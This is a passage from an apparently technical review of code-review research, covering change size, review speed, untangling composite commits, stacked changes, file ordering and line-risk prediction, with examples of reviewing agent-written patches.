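These results suggest that diff tools should keep related lines close together, as the syntax-aware diffs described earlier can do when a function has moved. Baum and colleagues also tested whether a better order of the changed parts helps. The section on file order discusses that test and how reviewers' comments become less frequent across many files.

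### Large changes and small ones

The same experiment is one of the few controlled tests of how the size of a change affects review. Each participant reviewed a small change of 31 lines, then two larger ones of 233 and 490 lines. On average, they found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the larger ones.

Those percentages might differ just because the small change had easier defects, so Baum and colleagues planted the same type of defect in changes of different sizes. They used swapped arguments, where a programmer passes the right values to a method in the wrong order. In the small change, a method for rearranging columns expected the old position before the new one, but the line that called it supplied the new position first. The reviewer had to compare the call with the method's definition to notice the mistake.

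Of the 50 participants, 38 (76%) found the swap in the small change. The 490-line change had two swaps. Among the 25 people who reviewed it as their first large change, nine (36%) found one of these swaps, and all nine had also found the swap in the small change. Ten others had found only the swap in the small change, and six missed both. The detection rate in the large change was between 32% and 40% for both swaps, whichever large change came first.

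A drop from 76% to between 32% and 40% is large, and differences between reviewers can't easily explain it, since the same people reviewed both changes. Tiredness seems to have played only a small part. The small change always came first, but participants found the swaps about as often when the 490-line change came last as when it came second. A more important difference is that the large change was also more complicated, with changes in 15 places instead of 3. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers miss more in a change that is both longer and more complex, but not what effect length has by itself.

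The experiment also doesn't settle why reviewers miss more in large changes. If large changes overload working memory, they should affect people with low memory scores most, but Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign of that. Participants may instead have put less effort into each line. Of the 92 people who submitted the small review, 24 gave up during the first large one and 13 during the second. Those who dropped out had done worse on the small review, so the true effect of size among ordinary programmers may be greater than the published one.

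Reviewers can find more defects in a larger change and still miss a larger share of them. Suppose a 100-line change has 2 defects and the reviewer finds 1, while a 1,000-line change has 20 and she finds 5. Her detection rate falls from 50% to 25% even though she finds more defects. Baum and colleagues report that the statistical models in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, a study of six large projects by Rigby, German and colleagues, linked larger changes with more defects found. That result is compatible with a falling detection rate, which nobody can calculate from project records because they include only the defects reviewers found.

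### The advice to review 200 to 400 lines

Limits on how much to review at once are older than pull requests. According to *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a book from the software company SmartBear, Fagan's inspections covered up to 250 lines. The more familiar advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines comes from a study SmartBear completed in 2006 at Cisco, the network equipment maker.

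In an article on CM Crossroads, SmartBear reported that the number of defects found per 1,000 lines fell sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines. Over ten months, 50 Cisco developers on three continents had reviewed every change to a conferencing product before adding it to the main version, for a total of 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. They used SmartBear's own tool, Code Collaborator, which displayed the old and new versions side by side and recorded the number of lines, the time spent and the defects logged. SmartBear advised 200 lines as a good limit for a review and 400 as the maximum.

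SmartBear treated defects found per 1,000 lines as a measure of how effective a review was. However, that figure combines two things:

*defects found per line = share of defects found × defects present per line*

Cisco's records contain only the quantity on the left. If large and small changes have equally many defects per line, a fall in that quantity means that reviewers missed more. But large changes often contain routine material, such as moved code or long lists of settings, which probably has fewer defects per line. In that case, the quantity would fall even if reviewers were just as good at finding defects in large changes.

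Review time further complicates the result. SmartBear found that reviewers generally logged around 15 defects an hour. Suppose a reviewer always works at that rate and stops after an hour. She finds 100 defects per 1,000 lines in a 150-line change, but only 25 per 1,000 in a 600-line change. She may well miss more defects in the larger change because she spent too little time on it. Splitting it into four parts would help only if she spent an hour on each, and she could have spent those four hours on the original change.

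SmartBear also advised reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. It calculated the 60 minutes from its other two limits, a maximum of 400 lines and a maximum speed of 400 lines an hour, so the figure is not an independent finding from the developers' results. SmartBear then cited the common belief that concentration declines after 60 to 90 minutes as support for the study as a whole.

Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, remarked that the study read a bit like a sales pitch because Cisco ended up using SmartBear's product. This commercial interest is a good reason to distrust the study's conclusion that lightweight, tool-based review works well. It matters less for the advice on how much code to review at a time, since a vendor gains little by telling customers to review less. The lack of information about missed defects is a more serious weakness.

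Baum and colleagues give the advice some independent support, because they knew how many defects each change contained and also found that reviewers do worse with larger changes. But they compared one change of 31 lines with two of 233 and 490, so their results can't show whether there is a threshold at 200 or 400 lines. To find one, researchers would have to plant similar defects in changes of equal difficulty but many different lengths. Until someone does, 200 to 400 lines is best treated as a rule of thumb.

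### How long a careful review takes

Reviewers are also commonly advised to read no more than 200 lines an hour. At that speed, a 1,000-line change takes five hours. If the reviewer also follows the advice to stop after 60 to 90 minutes, she needs four or five sessions. An agent that submits three changes of this size in a day creates 15 hours of reading, or about two working days for one person. At SmartBear's higher limit of 500 lines an hour, the 1,000-line review would take two hours.

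The limit of 200 lines an hour is associated with the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers record their work and review their own code before testing it. The best evidence on review speed comes from the same setting. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs from it, one of 371 and one of 246. They found that review speed affected the share of defects removed, even after they allowed for other differences such as the programmer's ability.

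This is stronger evidence than Cisco's, because Kemerer and Paulk could relate the defects programmers removed in review to those found later. They also tried to rule out the possibility that slower reviewers were simply better programmers. But nobody assigned the programmers a review speed, so some unmeasured difference could still explain part of the result. The programmers were also reviewing complete programs they had just written. Someone reading an agent's diff might need longer because she has to work out what the code is for, but she can skip the parts that haven't changed.

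The reviews in Baum's experiment show that lines per hour is a poor description of the work. The speeds below are the number of lines initially displayed divided by the average time.

| Change | Lines | Average review time | Approximate speed | Average share of defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feature | 31 | 8.5 minutes | 220 lines an hour | 59% |
| Change to the search feature | 233 | 26.9 minutes | 520 lines an hour | 35% |
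| Refactoring of file tasks | 490 | 23.9 minutes | 1,230 lines an hour | 35% |

Participants reviewed the refactoring more than twice as fast as the search feature and found the same share of defects in each. Much of the refactoring was moved code, while the search feature had more complicated logic. Participants averaged more than 1,000 lines an hour and found about three of the refactoring's nine defects, which is a poor result. They were clearly reading the code, though, although SmartBear's article claims that someone going that fast probably isn't looking at it at all.

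The slowest review in the table was the most successful, which fits the advice on speed, but it also covered the shortest and simplest change. To separate the effects of speed and size, an experiment would have to give people different amounts of time to review the same change, but Baum and colleagues let everyone take as long as they wanted.

Many programmers accept reviews far larger than any of these guidelines allow. Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023), in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, surveyed 75 people from companies and open-source projects, most of them with more than ten years' experience. The median limit they gave for the size of a review they would accept was 800 lines. Reading that much at 200 lines an hour takes four hours, and more than half of the respondents conduct over ten reviews a month. Few people can spare half a day for a single review, so most respondents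 probably read large changes much faster than that.

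## Splitting a change into parts that can be reviewed separately

A reviewer who can't spare half a day for a large change can ask for it in smaller parts, ideally one for each purpose. A composite (or tangled) change mixes unrelated purposes, such as a bug fix, a new feature and some renaming, in one submission. *Atomizer* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 11% to 40% of commits in real repositories are composite. One of its examples, from the cloud software project Pulumi, combines bug fixes and new features across 24 files and 131 separate places.

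### Setting refactorings aside

Many composite changes include refactorings, which seem to slow reviewers down. *Refactoring Practices in the Context of Modern Code Review* (AlOmar, AlRubaye and colleagues, 2021) compared 161 reviews of refactorings at Xerox with 161 other reviews of work by the same programmers on the same parts of the software. The refactoring reviews took longer and drew more discussion. *Code Review Practices for Refactoring Changes* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and Chouchen, 2022) also found longer reviews when it compared 5,505 refactoring changes to the cloud software OpenStack with an equal number of other changes. Both studies searched for the word "refactor" in the title or description, so they probably missed many refactorings that programmers mixed into other work without mentioning them.

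A tool can help by detecting a refactoring and showing only what else changed in the same code. *RAID* (Brito and Valente, 2021) describes a tool that does this on GitHub. When someone submits a pull request, RAID runs a detector called RefDiff, which looks for functions and other named elements that appear in both versions, even if they were renamed or moved. RAID then compares each old function with its new version. It adds buttons to the GitHub page beside the deleted function and the added one, and clicking either opens a window with the remaining differences.

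RAID handles Java, JavaScript, C and Go, but not Python. If it did support Python, the window for the discount change would look something like this:

```diff
-def discount(total):
-    if total >= 100:
+def discount_rate(total):
+    if total > 100:
         return 0.10
     return 0.0
```

The ordinary diff has eight changed lines in two files. This one has four, and the old and new conditions are close together.

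The same detector could mislead reviewers if its results were displayed differently. If a tool labelled the whole function "moved and renamed" and collapsed it, the changed comparison would be hidden, and the reviewer would have good reason to skip the only line that affects what customers pay. How a tool treats other edits inside refactored code therefore matters more than how many kinds of refactoring it detects. The table compares RAID with three similar tools, using descriptions from Brito and Valente, AlOmar and colleagues, and *RefactorInsight* (Kurbatova, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2021).

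| Tool | Where it runs | Types of refactoring | Other edits in the refactored code | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReviewFactor | Eclipse, a code editor | 5 | Unclear | Case study of two projects and a preliminary study with 35 developers |
| RefDistiller | Eclipse | 6 | Flags missing or extra edits as possible mistakes | Three projects and 15 developers |
| RAID | GitHub, in the Chrome browser | 13 | Shows them side by side | Eight developers for three months |
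| RefactorInsight | IntelliJ IDEA, a code editor | 40 in Java, 19 in Kotlin | Folds the method and adds a hint | Speed only |

ReviewFactor has people review refactorings after the other changes. If it classed the discount function as a refactoring, the reviewer would reach the altered comparison when she expected only routine code. RefDistiller looks for edits that don't belong in a refactoring, such as the altered comparison. RefactorInsight compares a moved method's old and new text and adds a hint that includes whether the text changed, so the reviewer would at least know to expand the folded code. However, Kurbatova and colleagues mention this detail only for plain moves, and the discount function was also renamed.

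RAID has the most evidence from everyday use. Two teams totalling eight developers used it for three months in 2020 at a company that makes software for musical products. They opened 325 pull requests, and RAID found refactorings in 84 of them. An ordinary diff showed a median of 14.5 added and deleted lines per moved function, while RAID showed 2. For extractions, in which a programmer takes code out of a function and makes it a new one, the median fell from 113 lines to 55. Since RAID's median for moves was 2 lines, at least half of the moved functions also contained an edit. Some of those edits may follow from the move itself, but a tool that hid moved functions completely would also hide the other edits.

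All eight developers said RAID improved on GitHub's diff. They used it selectively, clicking the button for 58% of functions that had been both moved and renamed but for only 13% of those with a new signature. Brito and Valente did not count defects or compare reviews with and without the tool, so the main benefit they measured is fewer lines on screen. They checked the detected moves and extractions by hand and found that ten (13%) were false. RefDiff also misses about a fifth of refactorings in Go, the language these teams used, and is more likely to miss one if the programmer edited the code heavily. RAID leaves GitHub's own diff in place, so when a move is missed, the review takes longer but the reviewer can still see all the changed code.

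A tool could also name the edit that remains. *Understanding Code Change with Micro-Changes* (Chen, Lanza and Hayashi, 2024) lists 20 small changes to conditions, including "Adjust Condition Boundary", which is the change from ">=" to ">". The paper's detector accounts for 67.1% of the changes to conditions in 73 Java projects. But it treats a renamed method as one deletion and one addition and leaves both out of the analysis, so it would miss the discount change even in Java. A tool would have to combine it with a move detector to show the reviewer that label.

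### Sorting the edits by purpose

Untangling tools try to sort all the edits in a composite change by purpose, whether or not any of them are refactorings. Each group then becomes a proposed commit. Suppose the shop's agent also corrected a spelling mistake in two messages, and the pull request has five hunks:

| Hunk | File | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pricing.py | Deletes "discount" |
| 2 | discounts.py | Adds "discount_rate" |
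| 3 | checkout.py | Calls "discount_rate" instead of "discount" |
| 4 | email.py | Corrects "recieve" to "receive" |
| 5 | receipt.py | Corrects "recieve" to "receive" |

Most untangling tools treat this as a clustering problem. They build a graph whose nodes are hunks or changed statements, and they connect two nodes with an edge if something suggests that they belong together. Hunks 2 and 3 get an edge because one defines a function that the other uses. Hunks 1 and 2 get one because their text is almost the same, and hunks 4 and 5 get one because they make the same replacement. Two hunks in the same function would also get an edge because they are close together.

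Each edge also has a weight that shows how strong the evidence is. A common procedure, agglomerative clustering, starts with every hunk in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most strongly connected groups until the remaining connections are weaker than a set threshold. Here it would probably end with hunks 1 to 3 in one group and hunks 4 and 5 in another. If the threshold is too low, everything ends up in one group, and if it is too high, nothing merges.

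The reviewer can now deal with the spelling corrections separately. But the changed comparison and the move are both in hunk 2, so no threshold separates them.

Researchers have mostly disagreed about which evidence to use for the edges. Herzig and Zeller (2013) split a change into individual operations and combined several scores, which they called confidence voters, to estimate whether two operations belonged together. ClusterChanges, a tool by Barnett and colleagues (2015), connects a changed definition with the places that use it, and connects two changed places if they use the same definition. Flexeme (2020) builds a graph of both versions of the program, including how names pass between parts of the code, and then applies agglomerative clustering. SmartCommit builds a graph of hunks, proposes groups that the developer can correct, and orders the groups so that code comes before anything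 that depends on it.

Edits that are connected in the code can have different purposes. In a commit that Zhu and colleagues took from the shadow-maint project, a programmer changed a variable's type to stop a compiler warning and also corrected a mistyped function name. Both edits involve the same variable, so a tool that groups edits by code dependencies puts them together, although either would make sense without the other.

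The tool Atomizer uses a language model to describe what each small piece of a change does and why someone would make it. The model groups pieces with similar purposes, then checks each group for pieces that don't fit and moves them elsewhere, for up to three rounds. With GPT-4o, this took about 48 seconds and cost 5 cents per C# commit.

Zhu and colleagues compared it with older methods on 1,612 composite commits, each made by merging two or three real ones. A method scores well if it recovers the original commits. UTango and HD-GNN, also in the table, use neural networks that learn from graphs of the code.

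| Method | Changed statements correct | All statements correct |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues (2015) | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| Herzig and Zeller | 28.3% | 62.4% |
| Flexeme | 33.0% | 78.2% |
| UTango | 45.4% | 88.9% |
| HD-GNN | 50.5% | 90.6% |
| Atomizer | 57.0% | 96.7% |

The second column of figures is less informative because it includes unchanged statements, which most of the methods classify correctly. If a commit covers 100 statements and 5 changed, a method that places 3 of those 5 correctly scores 60% on changed statements but 98% on all statements. The reviewer needs the changed statements in the right groups, and even Atomizer misplaces more than 40% of them.

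Atomizer's 57% may also be less impressive than it looks, because the C# results don't include a baseline that leaves each commit whole. Depending on how the scoring pairs groups with the original commits, that baseline could get about half of the changed statements right in a commit made by combining two. But some of Atomizer's "errors" may be reasonable groupings, since the original commits are not the only sensible way to divide the work. Atomizer scored slightly higher, 62% in C# and 65% in Java, on a small set of real composite commits that experts had divided by hand.

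Another system based on language models, ColaUntangle, uses several agents that weigh direct dependencies in the code against less obvious connections. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) reports that ColaUntangle improved on the best earlier method by 44% in C# and 82% in Java. These are relative gains, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages in the table. Language models have improved untangling, but for now a person should treat the groups they propose as suggestions.

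### Whether reviewers do better with separate parts

Even a perfect grouping is useful only if people review the parts better than the whole. Tao and Kim (2015) developed an untangling method and used it to test this with students. Students who saw a change split into groups answered questions about it more accurately than those who saw it whole, and took about as long.

di Biase and colleagues removed the untangling tool from the test by dividing a change themselves. They recruited 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students to review changes to JPacman, a small arcade game used in teaching. One change gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other was a refactoring that moved a method shared by all the enemies into their parent class. Together they came to about 100 lines in seven files, with three planted defects. Half the participants received everything in one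 pull request, and the other half received two.

| Result | One combined pull request (14 people) | Two separate pull requests (14 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

Participants who reviewed the change as separate pull requests did not find more defects or finish sooner, but they raised fewer false alarms, meaning comments that reported a problem where there was none. For example, one reviewer of the combined change claimed that only one class used a certain method, although other classes used it too. Screen recordings suggest that reviewers of the separate pull requests made fewer such mistakes because they opened more of the related files, which gave them a better chance of noticing that the code was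 correct.

That explanation is plausible, but the result is fragile because it rests on only seven comments in total and the team chose not to adjust for testing several outcomes at once. A standard adjustment for just the three kinds of comment would lower the threshold for significance to a p-value of about 0.017. The experiment also had too few people to rule out a moderate effect on defects in either direction.

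Developers nevertheless prefer separate changes. In the preliminary study for ReviewFactor, 33 of 35 developers said that refactorings can slow down the review of other changes. Some of di Biase's participants who reviewed the combined version asked for it to be split, and one wrote, "Please make different commit for these two features". Those who reviewed two pull requests rated the changes as better structured, but both groups understood the purpose of the changes equally well.

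The preference and the result may be compatible, because 100 lines is not much to read. Di Biase and colleagues note that their changes were of average size and difficulty, and that larger ones might give a different result. The participants also reviewed only one change, whereas the maintainer of a popular project may face many in a day. The drop in detection from small to large changes, described in the previous section, gives some reason to expect that splitting a 1,000-line change would help more. However, that comparison was between different amounts of code, and splitting a change leaves the same total to read, so it may help less than the drop suggests.

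The main reason to split an ordinary pull request is to make the change easier to discuss and undo. Splitting may not help reviewers catch more defects.

### Stacked changes

Separate pull requests are simple when the parts are independent, like the spelling corrections. Often one part depends on another. Stacked changes are a series of small dependent changes, each reviewed separately on top of the one before. The discount change could be a stack of two commits. The first only moves and renames the function:

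```diff
pricing.py
-def discount(total):
-    if total >= 100:
-        return 0.10
-    return 0.0

discounts.py
+def discount_rate(total):
+    if total >= 100:
+        return 0.10
+    return 0.0
```

The second changes the comparison:

```diff
discounts.py
 def discount_rate(total):
-    if total >= 100:
+    if total > 100:
         return 0.10
     return 0.0
```

The behavioural change is now hard to miss. A reviewer can approve the first commit, ask who requested the second, and reject it if nobody did. She can also safely use a tool that collapses pure moves, because the first commit contains nothing else.

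An untangling tool couldn't have produced this stack, because it only sorts the agent's finished edits into groups. The line with ">=" in discounts.py appears in the intermediate version but in neither the original nor the final one. To create that intermediate version, the agent has to commit the move before it changes the condition, or someone has to write it afterwards.

Splitting the work this way makes later corrections harder. Suppose the reviewer of the first commit wants the parameter "total" renamed "amount". The author changes it, and the condition becomes "amount >= 100". But the second commit was written for a line containing "total >= 100", so the author has to rebase it, which means reapplying its edits on top of the revised first commit. Git reports a conflict because that line has changed, and the author has to make the edit again by hand. In a stack of ten commits, a correction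 near the bottom can affect all the commits above it, including some that a reviewer has already approved.

Review platforms handle stacks differently. Gerrit treats each commit as a separate review and shows the commits it depends on. On GitHub, an author can open the second pull request against the branch of the first instead of the main version, so that the second shows only its own edits. If the project combines the first pull request's commits into one new commit when merging, the author may have to rebase the second. Sapling, a version-control system from Meta, can automate part of this work by rebasing a whole stack at once.

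An author can also put both commits in a single pull request. GitHub shows one diff for the whole pull request and one for each commit. A reviewer who opens only the overall diff will see the original eight lines again, with the changed comparison mixed into the move, so the author should ask her to read commit by commit.

Reading in layers has a drawback, because each diff leaves out the rest of the work. If the first layer adds a function that isn't called until the third, the reviewer of the first can't tell whether the function is needed. Delocalised defects, such as the swapped arguments in Baum's experiment, may also be harder to notice when the relevant lines are in different layers. A short description of the whole stack helps reviewers judge whether each part is needed, and a final look at the combined diff may help them notice defects that span layers.

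### Having agents divide their work

*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents RucTangle, a tool that divides an agent's finished patch into an ordered series of commits. The program must still run after every commit, a requirement that most untangling research omits but that Linux kernel developers already impose on anyone who submits a series of patches.

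One of their examples shows how a sensible-looking split can fail. A program keeps a list of storage systems and a setting that selects one of them. A patch replaces "local" with "sqlite" in both. If either edit is committed without the other, the setting refers to a system that isn't in the list and the program fails to start, so both edits have to go in the same commit.

RucTangle uses a language-model agent to group the edits into commits and propose an order for them. It then applies the commits one at a time, checking after each one that the project's tests will load. If a check fails, RucTangle tries a different order. If that doesn't work, the agent can revise the groups up to twice. If the problem remains, RucTangle merges neighbouring commits until the program runs.

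Jiang and colleagues tested RucTangle on 131 patches by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The typical patch had 21 hunks in seven files and added 350 lines. RucTangle produced a median of eight commits per patch, and every version passed the check. Four other methods, including an adapted Atomizer, produced at least one failing version in 20.6% to 37.4% of their series. But passing the check doesn't guarantee working code, because tests that load can still fail and RucTangle keeps any bug in the original patch.

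Bugs are also easier to trace when the code runs after every commit in the series. If a customer complains about paying full price for an order of 100, the shop can write a test for that order and use Git's bisect command to run it on versions from the middle of the series, each time halving the number of commits that could be responsible. With the two-commit stack, this would narrow the search to the one-line change, instead of all eight lines if the original pull request were a single commit.

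Jiang and colleagues tested whether this helps with repairs by giving two models 453 agent-written patches that had broken something, with and without RucTangle's commits and the bisect result. With this extra information, the success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% for the other. Of four further models tested on a smaller sample, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. Five of the six models also broke other tests more often when they had the extra information. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the bisect result from that of the division into commits, so the gains could come from either or both.

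All the repairers were agents, and Jiang and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether such commits help people review a patch. RucTangle also divides a patch only once it is finished, rather than having the coding agent commit its work in small steps. Benchmarks have begun to test related skills. In GitGoodBench, which Jiang and colleagues describe, agents organize uncommitted edits into commits, but only within a single file, and a language model judges the result.

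Commit messages may also mislead reviewers. In one patch, an agent had deleted code that added necessary line breaks to a program's help text. RucTangle put the deletion in a commit whose message called the line breaks "redundant" because other code supposedly added them. One repairing agent found the deletion and repeatedly proposed restoring the code, but it kept returning to the message and ran out of steps before fixing anything. A human reviewer who believed the message might well have approved the deletion.

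## File order, highlighted lines and risk scores

GitHub and Gerrit list the changed files alphabetically by path. In the shop's pull request with the spelling corrections, the order would be checkout.py, discounts.py, email.py, pricing.py, receipt.py. The reviewer would read the new condition before the old one, with the correction of "recieve" in between.

### Files at the end of the list

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined whether a file's place in the list affects how people review it. They collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that files near the top received more comments. The correlation was weak (−0.20), but the pattern remained when they accounted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test.

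Comments don't show what reviewers missed, so the researchers also ran an experiment. 106 participants, mostly software developers, each reviewed a change containing five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long. The first and last files each had a planted defect, and about half the participants saw these two files swapped.

One defect, which Fregnan and colleagues call the corner-case defect, resembles the shop's. The documentation promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. The other defect was a missing "break" statement in the shipping cost calculation, which meant that UK orders also incurred the surcharge for countries not on the list.

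| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 people (61%) | 18 of 50 people (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 people (52%) | 24 of 56 people (43%) |

For the corner case, the paper reports that participants had "64% lower odds to identify it when its file is last". Odds are the chance of finding the defect divided by the chance of missing it. With the file first, 34 people found the defect and 22 missed it, so the odds were 34 ÷ 22, or 1.55. With the file last, 18 found it and 32 missed it, so the odds were 18 ÷ 32, or 0.56, which is 64% lower. The chance of finding the defect falls by less. For example, a reviewer with a 50% chance has odds of 1. Reducing those odds by 64% gives 0.36, which is a chance of 0.36 ÷ 1.36, or about 26%.

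Later papers have misstated this result. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) says in one place that developers were 64% less likely to detect defects in the last file, and in another that they were 64% more likely to detect bugs in the first file. *Does Order Matter?*, by the same team, repeats the second version. By the counts in the table, people were 41% less likely to find the corner case when its file came last. Both versions also omit that the result holds for only one of the two defects.

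The difference for the missing break was small enough to be chance (p = 0.35). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this defect takes less effort to find than the corner case, which requires the reviewer to compare the code with its documentation. One participant said he always looks for "break" statements because he has forgotten them in his own code. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment was too small to show that position matters more for one defect than for the other.

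Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet 73% said afterwards that a file's position had not affected whether they found the corner case. Each had seen only one order, so they had little basis for judging.

### Files that later needed a fix

*Does Order Matter?* looks for an effect of file position in 330,343 past pull requests from 182 projects by counting how often a file's next change was a bug fix. This was the case for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in 30th position. The correlation is very weak (0.02), and part of the difference may come from the size of the pull request, since a file can be 30th only in a pull request with at least 30 files.

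The percentages cover only files that someone changed again, so they do not show that reviewers miss a bug in more than half of all files. A later fix is also a weak sign of a missed defect. The method counts a file as buggy if the next pull request to change it includes a commit to that file with a word like "bug", "fix" or "error" in its message. If the shop's developer later renames a folder and commits "Fix import path" to discounts.py, the file counts as buggy even if the review missed nothing. But if the next change adds a student discount, and a customer complains about the price of an order of 100 only after that, the file counts as clean.

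Two people checked a sample of 384 commit messages and agreed with at least 96% of the labels. That supports the choice of keywords, but it doesn't show that the earlier review missed the bug, because the bug may be older than the change under review. The analysis also doesn't adjust for file complexity.

The results for size are odd. The rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small pull requests give reviewers too little context. Many small pull requests may also be hurried fixes that soon need another fix. Rahman and colleagues warn against treating ten files as a target, and the weakness of the measure is another reason not to.

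Files in larger pull requests are also less likely to receive comments. Each additional file lowers the odds that any given file receives a comment by 8.7%. These reductions compound, so ten additional files lower the odds by about 60%. Neglect may not explain the whole drop, because large pull requests may contain more routine files that need no comment.

The paper contradicts itself about early files. Its results section reports that they have slightly lower bug rates, but its discussion describes them as "disproportionately associated with latent bugs" and gives a figure of over 57%. That figure is about the average for all positions, and the rate for first position is slightly below average, so the paper's data support the results section. Its statistical models of comments leave out position, so they can't show that early files receive more comments.

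In those models, files that later needed a fix did have 17% higher odds of having received a comment, after allowing for size. The paper interprets this as a gap between review activity and effectiveness. However, reviewers may have recognized which files were difficult, and their comments may have prevented other bugs. Fregnan's experiment is much better evidence that a file's position matters, because the researchers controlled the order and knew where the defects were.

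### Other ways to order files

In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 1,355 developers, 10.2% of those who rated alphabetical file order called it optimal and 53.9% called it suboptimal. Its defenders mostly liked that it is predictable. The paper also reports that 63.9% were concerned that the default order might make them miss bugs, but that figure combines the about 8% who answered "yes" when asked whether file order had ever affected their ability to detect a bug with those who answered "maybe".

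Many reviewers already choose their own order. *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the order of the first reviewer's comments in 23,241 pull requests. In 44.6% of them, the reviewer went back at least once to a file earlier in the alphabetical list. Of these reviews, 20.6% went from the largest change to the smallest, and 17.6% began with the files most similar to the pull request's title and description. When a pull request contained both tests and other code, the reviewer covered all the tests first in 29% of cases.

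Some of these matches are probably coincidences, because almost any rule has a fair chance of matching the order when a reviewer comments on only two files. Matches with the largest-first and most-similar-first orders became rare as the number of files grew. In larger reviews, reviewers stayed closer to the alphabetical list, perhaps because that was the easiest way to keep their place.

Reviewers who departed from alphabetical order commented on 42.1% of the files, compared with 39.0% for those who followed it. Bouraffa and colleagues take this as a reason to support other orders. But reviewers who comment on more files also have more opportunities to go back to an earlier one, so commenting on more files may lead to departures from alphabetical order rather than result from them.

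Putting the files with the largest changes first is easy, and it would work well in the shop's pull request. The changes to pricing.py and discounts.py are four lines each, so those files would appear together at the top. But if the agent had also regenerated a long list of postcodes, that file would come before both.

Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, compared largest-first order with alphabetical order on 9,475 past reviews of the code editor IntelliJ IDEA. An order scored 1 for a review if the first file that had received a comment was at the top, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if it was third, and so on. The average was 0.491 for random order, 0.538 for alphabetical and 0.560 for largest-first. The improvement over alphabetical order was larger for files in the programming language Kotlin, from 0.448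 to 0.538.

The comparison is biased in both directions. The reviewers had worked from alphabetical lists, so some files probably received comments just because they were near the top. But a file with more changed lines has more to comment on, which favours the largest-first order.

A more elaborate approach is to predict which files will need comments or revisions and list those first. Bouraffa and colleagues describe a test by Olewicki and colleagues, who based the predictions on the text of the changed lines and information about the review process. The 29 expert reviewers wrote 23% more comments with the new order than with alphabetical order. They were also somewhat better at identifying the files that needed attention, with precision up by 13% and recall by 8%. This is better evidence than a replay of old reviews because people used the new order, though more comments don't necessarily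 mean more defects found.

Putting tests first seems to shift reviewers' attention rather than increase it. Spadini and colleagues ran an experiment with 93 developers, which Bouraffa and colleagues also describe. Developers who started with the tests found more of the defects in the tests and about the same share of the defects in the main code.

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, who ran the working-memory experiment described earlier, favour placing related files next to each other, such as one that defines a function and one that calls it. Fregnan and colleagues point out that this doesn't determine which group should come first. Until tools offer a better order, an author or agent can say in the description where best to start, and a reviewer can begin a second pass from the bottom of the list.

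### Predicting which lines need attention

A tool can also rank individual lines. *Where Should I Look at?* presents RevSpot, a machine-learning tool that predicts which lines will receive a comment or need revision. There is fairly little research on such tools. *Automating Code Review* (2025), a literature review, cites three papers on predicting which parts of a change need special attention and 36 on recommending reviewers. According to *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026), datasets for predicting defective changes mostly label whole files.

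Labels for whole files can still be used to rank lines. A programmer trains a model to score files by risk, then estimates how much each word contributes to a file's score, for example by removing words and recalculating. Lines with the most high-scoring words go to the top. Suppose files that contain "if" and "total" have often needed fixes at the shop. The model would rank "if total > 100" above "return 0.0", which would help the reviewer. But it would give "if total >= 100" about the same rank. To flag the operator as suspicious, it would also need the old line.

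Another problem with predicting comments is that a model trained on past reviews learns what reviewers tend to comment on. Since most changes made during review concern maintainability, an accurate model might mostly flag unclear names and missing documentation. And if reviewers have repeatedly overlooked a certain kind of defect, lines containing it appear harmless in the training data.

### Hiding the parts that look safe

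Baum, Herbold and Schneider (2018), in *An Industrial Case Study on Shrinking Code Review Changesets through Remark Prediction*, tried to identify parts of a change that reviewers could skip. They used more than five years of records from a German software company, covering about 700,000 changed parts and 69,000 review remarks. Because the company's developers usually fixed problems in later commits for the same task, they could trace these fixes back to the code that had probably prompted them.

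The inputs for each part included the file's age, the number of people who had worked on it, the time since anyone last commented on it, the size of the change and whether only spacing had changed. Another was how surprising the new code was compared with the rest of the company's code. The output was a set of readable rules for which parts to skip, and developers at the company helped refine them.

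To choose between rules, the researchers weighed the work saved against the remarks lost:

*benefit = parts skipped − c × remarks missed*

Here *c* is the largest number of parts worth reviewing to catch one remark. A rule that skips 1,000 parts and misses 2 remarks is worthwhile if *c* is below 500. The formula gives every remark the same weight, although a wrong price harms a shop more than a misspelt comment.

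With the rules, reviewers could skip 25% of the changed parts and 23% of the changed lines of Java while missing about 1% of the remarks. Much of this reduction came from simple rules about the form of the change, which suggests that a team could get most of the benefit by hiding changes such as those in spacing. A standard rule-learning algorithm did little better than skipping parts at random. Some of the company's developers opposed the whole approach.

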